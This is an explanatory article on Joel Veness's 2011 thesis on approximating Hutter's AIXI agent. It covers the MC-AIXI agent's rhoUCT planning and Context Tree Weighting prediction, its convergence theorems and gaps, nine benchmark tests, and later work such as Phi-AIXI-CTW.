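# Joel Veness's doctoral thesis on approximating AIXI and learning games from self-play

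## What the thesis contains and the ideal it starts from

*Approximate Universal Artificial Intelligence and Self-Play Learning for Games* is the doctoral thesis of Joel Veness, an Australian computer scientist and chess programmer, who completed it at the University of New South Wales in 2011. In the first part, Veness builds a working agent that approximates AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal general learner, because AIXI itself can never run on a computer. In the second part, he describes a chess program that starts from random settings and learns to play well from games against itself.

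Veness calls the two parts "independent" in the abstract, and neither needs the other's results. The agent in the first part is not given the rules of its environment, while the chess program is given the rules and has to learn only how to evaluate positions. Both parts use search trees. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Veness had already written a tournament chess engine, Bodo, and a 2006 bachelor's thesis on expectimax, a search method for games with an element of chance. Expectimax is also the planning half of AIXI.

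The Chessprogramming wiki lists five supervisors for the thesis: Kee Siong Ng, Marcus Hutter, Alan Blair, William Uther and John Lloyd. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only Hutter. All but Lloyd also co-authored papers behind the thesis. The chess part is based on *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search*, by Veness, Silver and colleagues, from the 2009 NIPS conference on machine learning. The agent part is based on a short conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, and a much longer paper, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, both by Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010). The journal version of the longer paper came out in January 2011.

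The abstract makes cautious claims about the agent and bolder ones about chess. Veness sets out to show how to build and analyse "a very general agent" with the tools of Hutter's theory. Veness writes that it had been an open question whether the theory was relevant to people who build learning systems, and that the work suggests it is relevant and deserves more investigation. This claim is mild enough for a single working agent to support it. For chess, Veness claims that a new training method outperforms earlier self-play methods based on temporal-difference learning, which moves each position's score towards the score of a later one. The highlight is a program that reached master level from random initial weights.

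Those weights belong to an evaluation function, the formula a chess program uses to score a position without searching further. The program needs it because it cannot search to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. In self-play the program plays both sides of its own training games and adjusts the formula as it goes. Veness introduced a method for this called TreeStrap, which moves the formula's scores towards the results of the program's own search.

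### The general reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards. In the general form of the problem, an agent interacts with its environment in cycles, each time taking an action and then receiving a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent can base its actions only on its history, the full sequence of actions and percepts so far. The goal is to build an agent that collects as much reward as possible over time from an environment it does not know in advance.

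Suppose the environment is a box with two buttons that pays out one coin or none after each press. The agent presses left and gets a coin, then presses right and gets nothing. Perhaps only the left button pays. But the box might pay on every other press, whichever button the agent chooses, or left might pay for the first two presses and right from then on. Two presses aren't enough to tell which rule is correct, and in the general problem nobody has told the agent which kinds of rule to consider.

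The formal setting leaves the rules almost as open. In the journal paper, Veness and colleagues define an environment as a rule $\rho$ that gives the probability of any sequence of percepts $x_1 \dots x_n$, given the actions $a_1 \dots a_n$. They impose one main restriction:

$$\rho(x_{<n} \mid a_{<n}) = \sum_{x_n} \rho(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{<n}$ stands for the percepts before cycle $n$. Under the equation, the action in cycle $n$ cannot affect percepts the agent has already received, but the next percept may depend on the entire history. The definition therefore covers Markov decision processes, the standard textbook case, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. It also covers partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees only part of that state.

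The same definition describes both the true environment and the agent's environment model, which is the agent's own (possibly wrong) account of how percepts follow from actions. Rewards must lie within fixed bounds, and the agent counts them only up to a finite horizon of $m$ cycles, which can be arbitrarily large.

### The AIXI equation

If the agent knew the true probabilities, decision theory would settle what to do. If it only had to predict a sequence, without acting, there was already a general answer in Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a universal theory of artificial intelligence based on algorithmic probability*, joined the two theories, and AIXI is the result. Veness and colleagues state it as a single equation, which a little shorthand makes more compact. Let $x_k$ be the percept in cycle $k$, made up of an observation and a reward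 $r_k$. Let $n = t+m$ be the last cycle within the horizon, and let $a_{1:n}$ and $x_{1:n}$ stand for all the actions and all the percepts from cycle 1 to cycle $n$. The action AIXI selects in cycle $t$ is then

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{x_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_n} \sum_{x_n} \left[ \sum_{k=t}^{n} r_k \right] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:n}) = x_{1:n}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. $q$ is a program and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum is over every program that, given the listed actions as input, outputs exactly the listed percepts. These actions and percepts cover the real past and one imagined future. A single wrong past percept permanently excludes a program. Each remaining program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so one extra bit of length halves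 its weight.

The square brackets hold the total reward along the imagined future. The expectimax operation in front of them alternates between summing over the possible percepts, weighted by how probable the programs make them, and taking the best action at each of the agent's turns. The "arg max" at the far left returns the best first action rather than its value.

For the box with two buttons, the three candidate rules can be given invented lengths of 4 bits for "left pays", 5 for "every other press pays" and 7 for "left pays twice round, then right". Their weights are then 1/16, 1/32 and 1/128. (A fourth program, "right pays", might be as short as the first, but it contradicts the history.) With a horizon of one press, left earns a coin under the first two programs, which have a combined weight of 12/128, and right earns one under the second and third, which have a combined weight of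 5/128. Dividing by the total weight of the three remaining programs gives expected rewards of about 0.92 for left and 0.38 for right, so the agent presses left.

With a longer horizon, the value of an action also includes the value of what it reveals. If the agent presses left and gets nothing, only the third program still fits what it has seen, and the best next press is right. The equation accounts for this before the first press, because it maximises over each later action given the percepts that would come before it. AIXI will therefore make a press that loses a coin now if it would reveal enough to gain several later, and it needs no separate rule for exploration.

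The weights combine Ockham's preference for simple explanations with the advice, usually credited to Epicurus, to keep every explanation that fits the evidence. Simplicity here depends on the choice of universal machine $U$, because a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. The equation does not specify which $U$ to use.

Every program in the sum is deterministic, but AIXI can still deal with chance. Veness and colleagues give an equivalent form in which the last sum runs over environments $\rho$, including random ones, instead of programs. Each environment has weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$, where $K(\rho)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it. This form is a mixture environment model, a weighted average of many models whose weights change by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive. It is also the easiest form to approximate, since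 one can replace the enormous class of environments with a smaller one and leave the rest of the equation unchanged.

### Why AIXI is a standard and not an algorithm

The two halves of the equation are hard to compute for different reasons. The expectimax calculation is finite, so a large enough computer would finish it, but the number of futures to search grows exponentially with depth. The box has two actions and two possible percepts, which give four combinations per cycle, so a search 20 cycles deep must go through $4^{20}$ futures, about 1.1 trillion. With realistic observations, the search becomes infeasible at much shallower depths.

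No computer could finish the sum over programs. There are infinitely many of them, some run forever without producing the required output, and no general procedure can identify which ones will (Turing's halting problem). A computer can run more programs for longer, bringing the totals closer to their true values, but we can never know how far off they still are. This is why both papers on the agent use the phrase "only asymptotically computable".

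Veness and colleagues conclude in the conference paper that AIXI is best understood as an "optimality notion", a definition of the best decisions given unlimited computation. The journal paper compares it to empirical risk minimisation, the principle in statistical learning of choosing the rule that makes the smallest error on the data, and to minimax, the principle in games of choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax defines perfect chess, and although no machine can carry it out from the opening position, practical chess programs are based on it.

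The analogy seems fair, but by 2009 people had been writing working minimax programs for decades. Hutter had proved that the AIXI agent is optimal in several senses, but there were very few working implementations of it.

### What "first" means

Both papers describe the agent as the first computationally feasible (or "tractable") approximation to AIXI, a claim that is absent from the thesis abstract. Veness and colleagues list several earlier attempts in their survey of related work, so the word "first" needs some care.

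The oldest attempt named after AIXI is Hutter's AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for less than time $t$ per cycle, runs them all, and follows the one with the highest provable lower bound on its value. Hutter showed that it is superior to any other agent within the same limits on time and space. It is computable but far from feasible, so it does not undermine the claim. There are about $2^l$ bit strings to try, which is more than $10^{30}$ when $l$ is 100. Veness and colleagues group it with other exhaustive schemes that are impractical in general, though people have applied some of them successfully in particular cases.

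In 2006, Jan Poland and Hutter got universal learning to run on very small problems. They used brute-force search on repeated 2 × 2 matrix games, in which two players repeatedly choose between two moves, and found that AIXI behaved differently from a learner that follows the advice of a pool of experts. This was a feasible computation of something close to AIXI, so on a literal reading it came before Veness's. However, brute-force search does not scale to larger problems.

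Sergey Pankov's 2008 paper, *A computational approximation to the AIXI model*, replaces the full sum over programs with a random sample drawn according to their algorithmic probability, so shorter programs turn up more often. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a closely related kind of sampling in 2002. Because of Pankov's paper, it is wrong to call later work the "first approximation to AIXI" without qualification.

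The conclusion of the journal paper makes a more careful claim, that the agent is the first feasible one to approximate the ideal "directly" and "scalably". Both adverbs are in italics, but the paper doesn't define them. Judging by the rest of the paper, "directly" means that the agent keeps the structure of the equation and replaces each half with a counterpart that needs less computation. A sampling search called ρUCT replaces expectimax, and Context Tree Weighting, a data compression method, replaces the sum over programs with a sum over a large family of simpler predictors, still with a bias towards the simple ones. But "directly" in this sense hardly excludes Pankov, who samples actual programs and in that respect stays closer to Hutter's definition than Veness does.

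So the claim depends on the word "scalably", and the evidence for that is better. The computation needed to process one more cycle of experience does not increase as the history gets longer, even though the agent averages over a huge number of models. More search and more experience also improved its results on the hardest test problem in the paper. The authors acknowledge that the agent will do badly where simple predictors of this kind do badly, and they call it unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. The paper's experiments compare the agent with U-Tree and Active-LZ, two general learning agents that do not come from AIXI, but not with Pankov's method.

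Hutter (2012) later wrote in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, for the first time, the same agent could adapt to a diverse range of environments without any domain knowledge, and learn games such as TicTacToe and Pacman by trial and error. This claim is harder to defend than the one in the journal paper. U-Tree, which dates from 1996, also builds its model of the world from raw experience, and Veness and colleagues ran it on several of the same problems as their own agent. But their agent was the first approximation of AIXI that could handle problems well beyond toy size on an ordinary workstation.

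## How the AIXI approximation works and what is proved about it

Veness and colleagues call their agent MC-AIXI. "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, the use of random samples in place of an exact calculation. In each cycle the agent plans by using ρUCT to estimate the reward each action would bring under its current environment model. It then acts, receives a percept and updates the model with a version of Context Tree Weighting (CTW). The planner accepts any environment model, and a weighted average of environment models is itself an environment model, so the planner can use the average that CTW computes directly.

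### Planning with random samples

An exact expectimax search takes on the order of $|\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{X}|^m$ steps, where $|\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of action-percept combinations and $m$ is the horizon. Tic-tac-toe, one of the test problems, has 9 actions and 19,683 observations (three possible contents for each of nine squares). Even without counting rewards, that makes 177,147 combinations per cycle and about $10^{47}$ futures at the nine-cycle horizon used in the experiments.

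ρUCT samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures instead. It extends UCT, a search algorithm from 2006 that plans from a known current state. ρUCT uses the agent's whole history as the state. The search tree has decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, and chance nodes, where the environment responds. Each node stores a visit count and the average reward collected from that point on. One simulation has four phases:

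1. Selection: starting from the present, the search moves down the existing tree. It picks an action at each decision node and samples a percept from the model at each chance node, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: the search adds a new node there.
3. Simulation: from the new node onwards, the search picks actions at random and samples percepts from the model until it reaches the horizon.
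4. Backpropagation: the search goes back up the path and includes the reward from this future in each node's average.

ρUCT can stop after any number of simulations. When time runs out, it returns the first action with the highest average reward.

During selection, the search tries every untried action first. After that, at a node with history $h$, it picks the action

$$\arg\max_{a}\left[\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}\right]$$

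Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward after action $a$, $T$ counts visits, $m$ is the number of cycles left, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest possible rewards in one cycle. The first term is high for actions that have done well so far, and the second is high for actions with few visits.

Suppose the box with two buttons has four presses remaining, and the search has tried the left button 90 times, for an average of 3 coins, and the right button 10 times, for an average of 2. With $C=1$, left scores 0.75 + 0.23 = 0.98 and right scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the next simulation goes right. With $C=0.5$, the scores are 0.86 and 0.84, so it goes left. Raising $C$ therefore makes the search tree shallower and bushier.

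The main subtlety in moving from UCT to ρUCT is that the model must change during the search. After each sampled percept, ρUCT updates the model as if the agent had really received that percept. In the box, a simulated press of left that pays nothing leaves only the rule "left pays twice, then right", so left never pays again in that future. Without these updates, the model would still give left its original 0.92 chance of paying on the next press, although none of the three candidate rules allows left to pay then. Worse, information would have no value in the search, because no simulated result could change what the agent expects afterwards.

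After each simulation, the program has to restore the model to its state before the simulation. Copying all the trees each time would be slow, so the program works backwards through the simulated percepts and reverses each update. The time this takes depends on the length of the simulated future, not on how long the agent has been running.

The inventors of UCT had proved that its estimates converge to the correct values in Markov decision processes with a finite horizon, given a suitable $C$. Since ρUCT treats histories as states, the result also applies to it, and $\hat V$ converges to the exact expectimax value with probability 1 as the number of simulations goes to infinity. This value is calculated from the model, so if the model is wrong, the action the search converges on may not be the best one in the real environment.

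### Predicting the next bit

MC-AIXI encodes its history as a string of bits and predicts percepts one bit at a time. Its basic predictor is the prediction suffix tree, which uses a variable number of the most recent bits. One example tree has three leaves, each giving the probability that the next bit is 1. That probability is 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00.

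The example comes from *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (1995), in which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens developed CTW to compress data. Earlier methods typically used the data to pick out one state of the source and predicted from that. These methods needed settings that made no difference in the long run but could matter a lot for sequences of realistic length. Willems and colleagues avoided the choice by averaging over all the trees.

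Each leaf has to learn its own probability, and it does so with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

The estimate starts at 1/2, rises to 3/4 after a single 1 and reaches about 0.95 after ten 1s in a row.

The shape of the tree is also unknown, so each shape $M$ gets a prior weight of $2^{-\Gamma_D(M)}$, where $\Gamma_D(M)$ is the length of a binary code for the shape. The code has a 1 for every node that splits and a 0 for every leaf, except that leaves at the maximum depth $D$ need no symbol because they cannot split. With $D=3$, the three-leaf tree has a five-bit code and a weight of 1/32. The weights add up to 1 over all trees, and large trees get very little weight.

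There are 5 trees of depth at most two, 677 of depth at most four and 458,330 of depth at most five. The number grows roughly like $2^{2^D}$, and the experiments used depths of 32 to 96. Adding up the trees one at a time is impossible in practice at those depths, but CTW computes the exact sum in about $D$ steps per bit.

It does this with a single full binary tree of depth $D$, the context tree. Each node counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context, and every suffix tree is a pruned version of this one. At each node $n$ above the bottom level, the program computes

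$$P^n = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(n) + \tfrac12\,P^{n0}P^{n1}$$

where $\mathrm{KT}(n)$ is the probability that the estimator assigns to the whole sequence of bits seen in that context. At the bottom level $P^n$ is just $\mathrm{KT}(n)$. The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that split. The two branches of a split predict different bits, so their probabilities multiply. Multiplying out the formula from the root downwards produces one term for every possible tree, with exactly the right prior weight. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from the root to the bottom, so the program recalculates those and leaves the rest alone.

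### A worked example

Veness and colleagues illustrate the context tree with depth 2 and the history 1001. The first two bits, 10, serve only as context. The third bit, a 0, follows 10, and the fourth, a 1, follows 00. The root holds both of these bits as the sequence 01, and so does its "0" child, because both bits come after a 0. Below the "0" child, the node for 10 holds the 0 and the node for 00 holds the 1. The other half of the tree is empty, and an empty node has probability 1.

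For the sequence 01, the KT estimator gives the first bit probability 1/2 and the second 1/4, which makes 1/8. The two bottom nodes with one bit each have probability 1/2. So

$$P^{0} = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac12\cdot\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac{3}{16}, \qquad P^{\text{root}} = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac12\cdot\left(\tfrac{3}{16}\cdot 1\right)=\tfrac{5}{32}$$

With only five trees, we can check this against the direct sum.

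| Tree | Prior weight | Probability of the two bits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4/64 |
| Split on the last bit | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Split on the last bit, and again if it was 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 |
| Split on the last bit, and again if it was 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Split on both bits in every case | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 |

The products add up to 10/64, or 5/32. Dividing each product by the total gives the new weights under Bayes' rule. The tree with no split falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while the two trees that distinguish 10 from 00 each rise from 0.125 to 0.2. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, for example, the program computes the root value with a 1 added and divides it by the old root value.

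Willems and colleagues also put a limit on what it costs not to know the right tree. Compared with an ideal code based on the true tree and its probabilities, compressing $T$ bits takes at most

$$\Gamma_D(M) + |L|\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{T}{|L|}\right) + 2$$

extra bits. Here $|L|$ is the number of leaves in the true tree, and $\gamma(z)$ is $\tfrac12\log_2 z+1$ for $z\ge1$ (and $z$ below that). For the three-leaf tree with $D=3$, this comes to about 23 bits for a sequence of 1,000 bits and only 38 for a sequence of a million.

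### From a bit predictor to an agent

An agent chooses its own actions, so it doesn't need to predict them. Before each percept, the program appends the bits of the chosen action to the history but does not update the KT estimators. The probability of a percept can then depend on the action, but the program never treats the agent's choices as evidence about the world.

In the box, one bit encodes the button and one encodes the coin. A tree that splits once, on the button, can represent the rule "left pays". The rule "every other press pays" takes two levels, because the previous coin comes before the current button in the history and a suffix tree cannot skip a bit to reach an earlier one.

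In the conference paper, Veness and colleagues used one context tree for all the bits of a percept. A single tree can confuse observation bits with reward bits, because the same recent bits may sometimes come before one and sometimes before the other. The journal paper introduced FAC-CTW, which has a separate tree for each percept bit. Tic-tac-toe has 18 observation bits and 3 reward bits, so it needs 21 trees. The $i$-th tree uses the last $D+i-1$ bits, which include the earlier bits of the same percept, so all the trees reach equally far into the past. The full mixture is the product of the mixtures for each tree, and the program can update each one separately.

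Another option was to treat the whole percept as one symbol from a large alphabet, but two tic-tac-toe boards that differ in a single square would then become unrelated symbols.

With exact planning, the agent's equation would be almost the same as AIXI's. The maximising, the summing and the total reward stay as they are, and only the last sum changes:

$$\text{AIXI:}\quad \sum_{\rho} 2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n}) \qquad\qquad \text{MC-AIXI:}\quad \sum_{M} 2^{-\Gamma(M)}\,\Pr(x_{1:n}\mid M, a_{1:n})$$

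In the second sum, $M$ is a set of suffix trees, one for each percept bit, and $\Gamma(M)$ is their total code length. Both sums give simpler models more weight, but AIXI's sum covers all computable environments, while MC-AIXI's covers only suffix trees of limited depth.

This is a big reduction. A box that gives a reward on every prime-numbered press has a short program, but no fixed number of recent bits is enough to predict its rewards. Simplicity is also measured by the size of the tree instead of the length of the program. A rule that copies the bit from 20 places back is a short program, but as a suffix tree it needs $2^{20}$ leaves, over a million, and each leaf has to learn from its own data. The tree's prior weight is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Still, the idea has lasted, and the blog post *Approximating Solomonoff Induction* (2024) describes approximations based on factored CTW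 as "reasonably effective".

### Three theorems

The first theorem in the journal paper is about prediction. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $\xi$ a mixture over a class $\mathcal M$, in which each model $\rho$ has prior weight $w_0^\rho$. For any sequence of actions and every model $\rho$ in the class,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{x_k}\bigl(\mu(x_k\mid\cdot)-\xi(x_k\mid\cdot)\bigr)^2\right]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w_0^\rho} + D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)$$

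where the dots stand for the history and the current action. The left side is the total expected squared error of the mixture's predictions over $n$ cycles. On the right, $D_{1:n}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\rho$'s predictions are from the truth and is zero if $\rho$ is the true environment. So if the true environment is in the class with weight 1/32, the total error can never exceed $\ln 32$, about 3.5, however long the agent runs. The proof relies on the fact that the mixture gives every sequence at least $w_0^\rho$ times the probability that $\rho$ gives it, so it cannot fall far behind any model in the class.

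An environment with fixed probabilities is never exactly in FAC-CTW's model class, because the KT estimates keep changing. Veness and colleagues use the bound from data compression to show that the divergence still grows only logarithmically, provided the environment is stationary and $n$-Markov and the trees are deep enough. An environment is $n$-Markov if the next percept depends only on the last $n$ cycles and the current action, and stationary if that dependence stays the same over time. Under these conditions, the error per cycle shrinks at the rate $\log t/t$, where $t$ is the number of cycles.

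The second theorem is about the value of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Let $v_\Upsilon$ be the reward that the FAC-CTW model predicts for a policy up to the horizon, and $v_\mu$ the true expected reward. Under the same conditions, over a lifetime of $b$ cycles,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}\left[(v_\Upsilon-v_\mu)^2\right]\;\le\;2H^3r_{\max}^2\left[\Gamma(M)+\sum_{j}|L_j|\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{b}{|L_j|}\right)\right]$$

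Here $H$ is the longest planning horizon, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $|L_j|$ is the number of leaves in the $j$-th tree of the true environment. The right side grows as $\log b$, so the average error goes to zero.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. For a box that pays on every other press, with a horizon of ten presses and trees of depth two, the bound allows a typical error of about 2.4 coins out of 10 after 10,000 presses and 0.3 after a million. Doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by roughly eight. An agent would almost certainly learn this box much faster, since the bound is a worst case.

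Both theorems cover only the actions the agent takes. An agent that always presses left can learn to predict accurately what happens when it presses left and still be wrong about what pressing right would do, so accurate predictions alone don't guarantee good behaviour.

The third theorem does concern good behaviour, and it needs a further condition: the environment must be ergodic. This means that some policy makes every possible stretch of $n$ cycles come up again and again, so that no mistake is permanent. A box that jams for good after one wrong press is not ergodic. Take a mixture over a countable set of stationary, ergodic, $n$-Markov environments, and an agent that in each cycle picks the action with the highest value under this mixture, planning all the way to the end of its life. The theorem states that this agent is self-optimising: for every environment in the set,

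$$\frac1m v_\rho^m(\pi_m)-\frac1m V_\rho^m\to 0 \quad\text{as } m\to\infty$$

Here $\pi_m$ is the agent's policy for a lifetime of $m$ cycles, $v_\rho^m(\pi_m)$ is its expected total reward, and $V_\rho^m$ is the best possible expected total. If the lifetime is long enough, the agent's average reward gets arbitrarily close to that of an agent that knew the environment from the start.

The proof treats the last $n$ cycles as a state, which turns each environment into a finite Markov decision process. Hutter had already shown that self-optimising policies exist for such processes when they are ergodic, and that if any policy is self-optimising for a class of environments, then the policy that plans with a mixture over that class is too. The theorem does not give a convergence rate.

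### The gap between the theorems and the agent

Veness and colleagues want to conclude that MC-AIXI itself is self-optimising, but they admit that the argument "isn't completely rigorous". The third theorem requires a countable set of models, but the KT estimator averages over a continuous, and therefore uncountable, range of probabilities. They reply that replacing each estimator with a fine grid of fixed probabilities would give nearly the same behaviour. This is plausible, but it leaves a smaller gap, because the theorem covers only environments in the set and the true probability may fall between two grid points. They leave the continuous case open.

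The other gaps come from limits on computing time. The convergence result for ρUCT requires unlimited simulations, but the agent ran 500 per decision while learning its model. Domshlak and Feldman later argued in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is "unlikely to be the best fit" for this kind of planning, where an agent chooses each action as it goes.

MC-AIXI also looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, depending on the problem, while the agent in the third theorem plans to the end of its life. A search that short ignores the value of information that becomes useful only beyond the horizon, so the agent may never try the actions whose outcomes are most uncertain.

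To make up for this, Veness and colleagues made the agent explore during learning by taking a random action with probability $\epsilon\gamma^t$ in cycle $t$, with $\epsilon$ between 0.9 and 0.9999. In one maze problem this probability halved about every 6,900 cycles. The first theorem still applies, since it holds for any sequence of actions, and random presses provide data about the neglected button. But the third theorem is about an agent that never acts at random and explores only when it calculates that exploring is worthwhile.

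## Tests of the agent on nine small problems, and the research that followed

None of the three theorems covers the version of MC-AIXI that Veness and colleagues ran, so the case for the agent depends on its test results. They tested it on nine problems, mostly standard benchmarks. The eight smaller ones are easy for a planner that knows the rules, but MC-AIXI had to learn the rules from experience.

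- 1D maze: a row of four cells with a reward in the third. Every cell looks the same to the agent.
- Cheese maze: a mouse looks for cheese and senses only the walls next to it, which look alike in several places.
- Tiger: one door hides a tiger (−100) and the other hides gold (+10). Listening costs 1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time.
- Extended Tiger: the gold is worth 30, but the agent starts on a chair. Listening helps only while it is sitting, and it must stand up to open a door.
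- 4 × 4 grid: the agent earns 1 for reaching the bottom right corner and then lands in a random cell. Again, all cells look the same.
- Tic-tac-toe, against an opponent that moves at random.
- Rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent that repeats rock whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random.
- Kuhn poker: a three-card version of poker, against an opponent with a game-theoretically optimal strategy.
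- Partially observable Pacman: the arcade game in a 17 × 17 maze, with only 16 bits of information about nearby walls, food and ghosts.

In each experiment, the agent first learned while taking some of its actions at random. At various points, the authors switched off the random actions and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows how much experience and search MC-AIXI needed for near-optimal play on the eight smaller problems, and the average reward per cycle it then earned. The last column gives the result with a simpler planner in place of ρUCT.

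| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with one-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
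| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

MC-AIXI reached the best possible average on three problems where we can work it out by hand. In the grid, an agent that sees nothing can do no better than alternate between right and down, which earns 15/62, or about 0.24. In Kuhn poker the best average is 1/18, or about 0.06. In rock-paper-scissors, the best plan is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. This takes four rounds on average and gains one point, so it earns 0.25 per round.

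The agent needed 2,000 times as much experience with Kuhn poker as with the cheese maze, although Kuhn poker has fewer actions and fewer possible observations. This is probably because an edge of 1/18 of a chip per round is hard to detect when the luck of the deal decides most rounds.

### Comparisons with other agents and planners

The authors compared MC-AIXI with two other general learning agents. U-Tree sorts histories into states, and splits a state when its histories seem to lead to different rewards. Active-LZ bases its predictions on Lempel–Ziv compression. MC-AIXI matched or beat both on every problem they ran on. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it could not handle tic-tac-toe because it goes through every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most problems, but testing for splits took so long that the authors planned for only 50,000 cycles in two days.

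There was no public version of U-Tree, so they wrote their own and tuned it for each problem. They note that its settings can change its results dramatically, so someone with more experience of U-Tree might have got better results. For Active-LZ, they first checked that their version reproduced the published results.

The one-step planner tries each possible first action many times, continues with random actions, and picks the action with the best average. On most problems it did about as well as ρUCT. Some of the small gaps are probably due to chance. In Tiger, for example, opening the wrong door loses 100 points, so an average over 5,000 cycles can easily be off by 0.1.

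Extended Tiger is the clear exception. An agent that stands up and then acts at random will soon open a door, and half the time it meets the tiger. The one-step planner therefore always rates standing up as bad, however confidently it can predict the tiger's position. The planner's score of −0.97 is roughly what an agent would get by listening forever. ρUCT rates standing up by the best action that can follow it, so it finds the gold.

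Veness and colleagues attribute the other near-ties to their "modest set of test domains", where learning an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. So the tests are better evidence for the agent's learning than for its planning.

### Pacman

Pacman is far larger, with about $10^{60}$ underlying states, and nobody knows the best possible score. The authors reported results only for their own agent. The agent lost 1 point for every move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. It gained 10 for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

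The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable. It sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby, which is unsurprising because it searched only four cycles ahead and no action led to anything good or bad within that distance. Its score improved with both experience and search.

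### How much the tests show

An agent with a single design learned nine quite different tasks without being told the rules of any of them, which is a real achievement. But the authors chose the tree depth, planning horizon and exploration schedule separately for each problem, and these choices gave the agent some knowledge of the task.

The tic-tac-toe result is also weak evidence of how well the agent would play against a competent opponent, because its opponent moved at random. Its score of 0.60 per cycle is good, since winning every game in three moves would earn 0.67.

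Veness and colleagues wrote that the agent had two main limitations. Its model class was narrow, and full Bayesian exploration was intractable at realistic planning horizons. They thought harder problems might need a better substitute for such exploration than random actions.

In 2012 Hutter was much more enthusiastic, calling the work a "practical breakthrough" that was "finally muting earlier critique" that universal AI is only a theory. He was a supervisor and co-author, so he was not an independent judge. MC-AIXI does answer any critics who meant that nobody could build a working agent from the theory, but nine small tests are not enough to answer any who meant that the theory was no help with problems people care about.

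Ten years later, Ng, who had supervised and co-written the work, was more cautious. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) wrote that whether a good practical approximation is possible "remains an open problem". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls algorithms in this tradition "still impractical" and adds that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence.

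The choice of prior can also cause a problem for AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter showing that, with a sufficiently bad prior, AIXI can be convinced that any departure from a certain policy will bring zero reward forever. It then never departs from the policy, so it never finds out that its belief was wrong. MC-AIXI's random actions would have given it at least some evidence against such a belief.

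### Wider model classes

The 2010 paper had already proposed a way to widen the narrow model class. A context tree can branch on any fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the history, instead of the most recent bits, and the fast exact sum still works. Ng's group later built an agent of this kind, Φ-AIXI-CTW, which also uses ρUCT for planning.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested it on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. At each step the agent could do nothing, quarantine some people or vaccinate some, and it saw only unreliable test results. They gave it 1,489 candidate questions, such as whether the observed infection rate was above some level, and a selection procedure kept the useful ones. The agent learned to quarantine almost all the time when vaccines were weak and to mostly vaccinate when they were strong. U-Tree and another method that splits states did not improve.

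Much of the success depended on the questions. When random forests, a standard method, selected them instead, the agent's performance did not improve and even declined. The agent also never learned that vaccinating the same person more than twice is a waste, because the available questions could not express this. So Φ-AIXI-CTW can model much richer environments than MC-AIXI, but people have to supply more of the relevant concepts.

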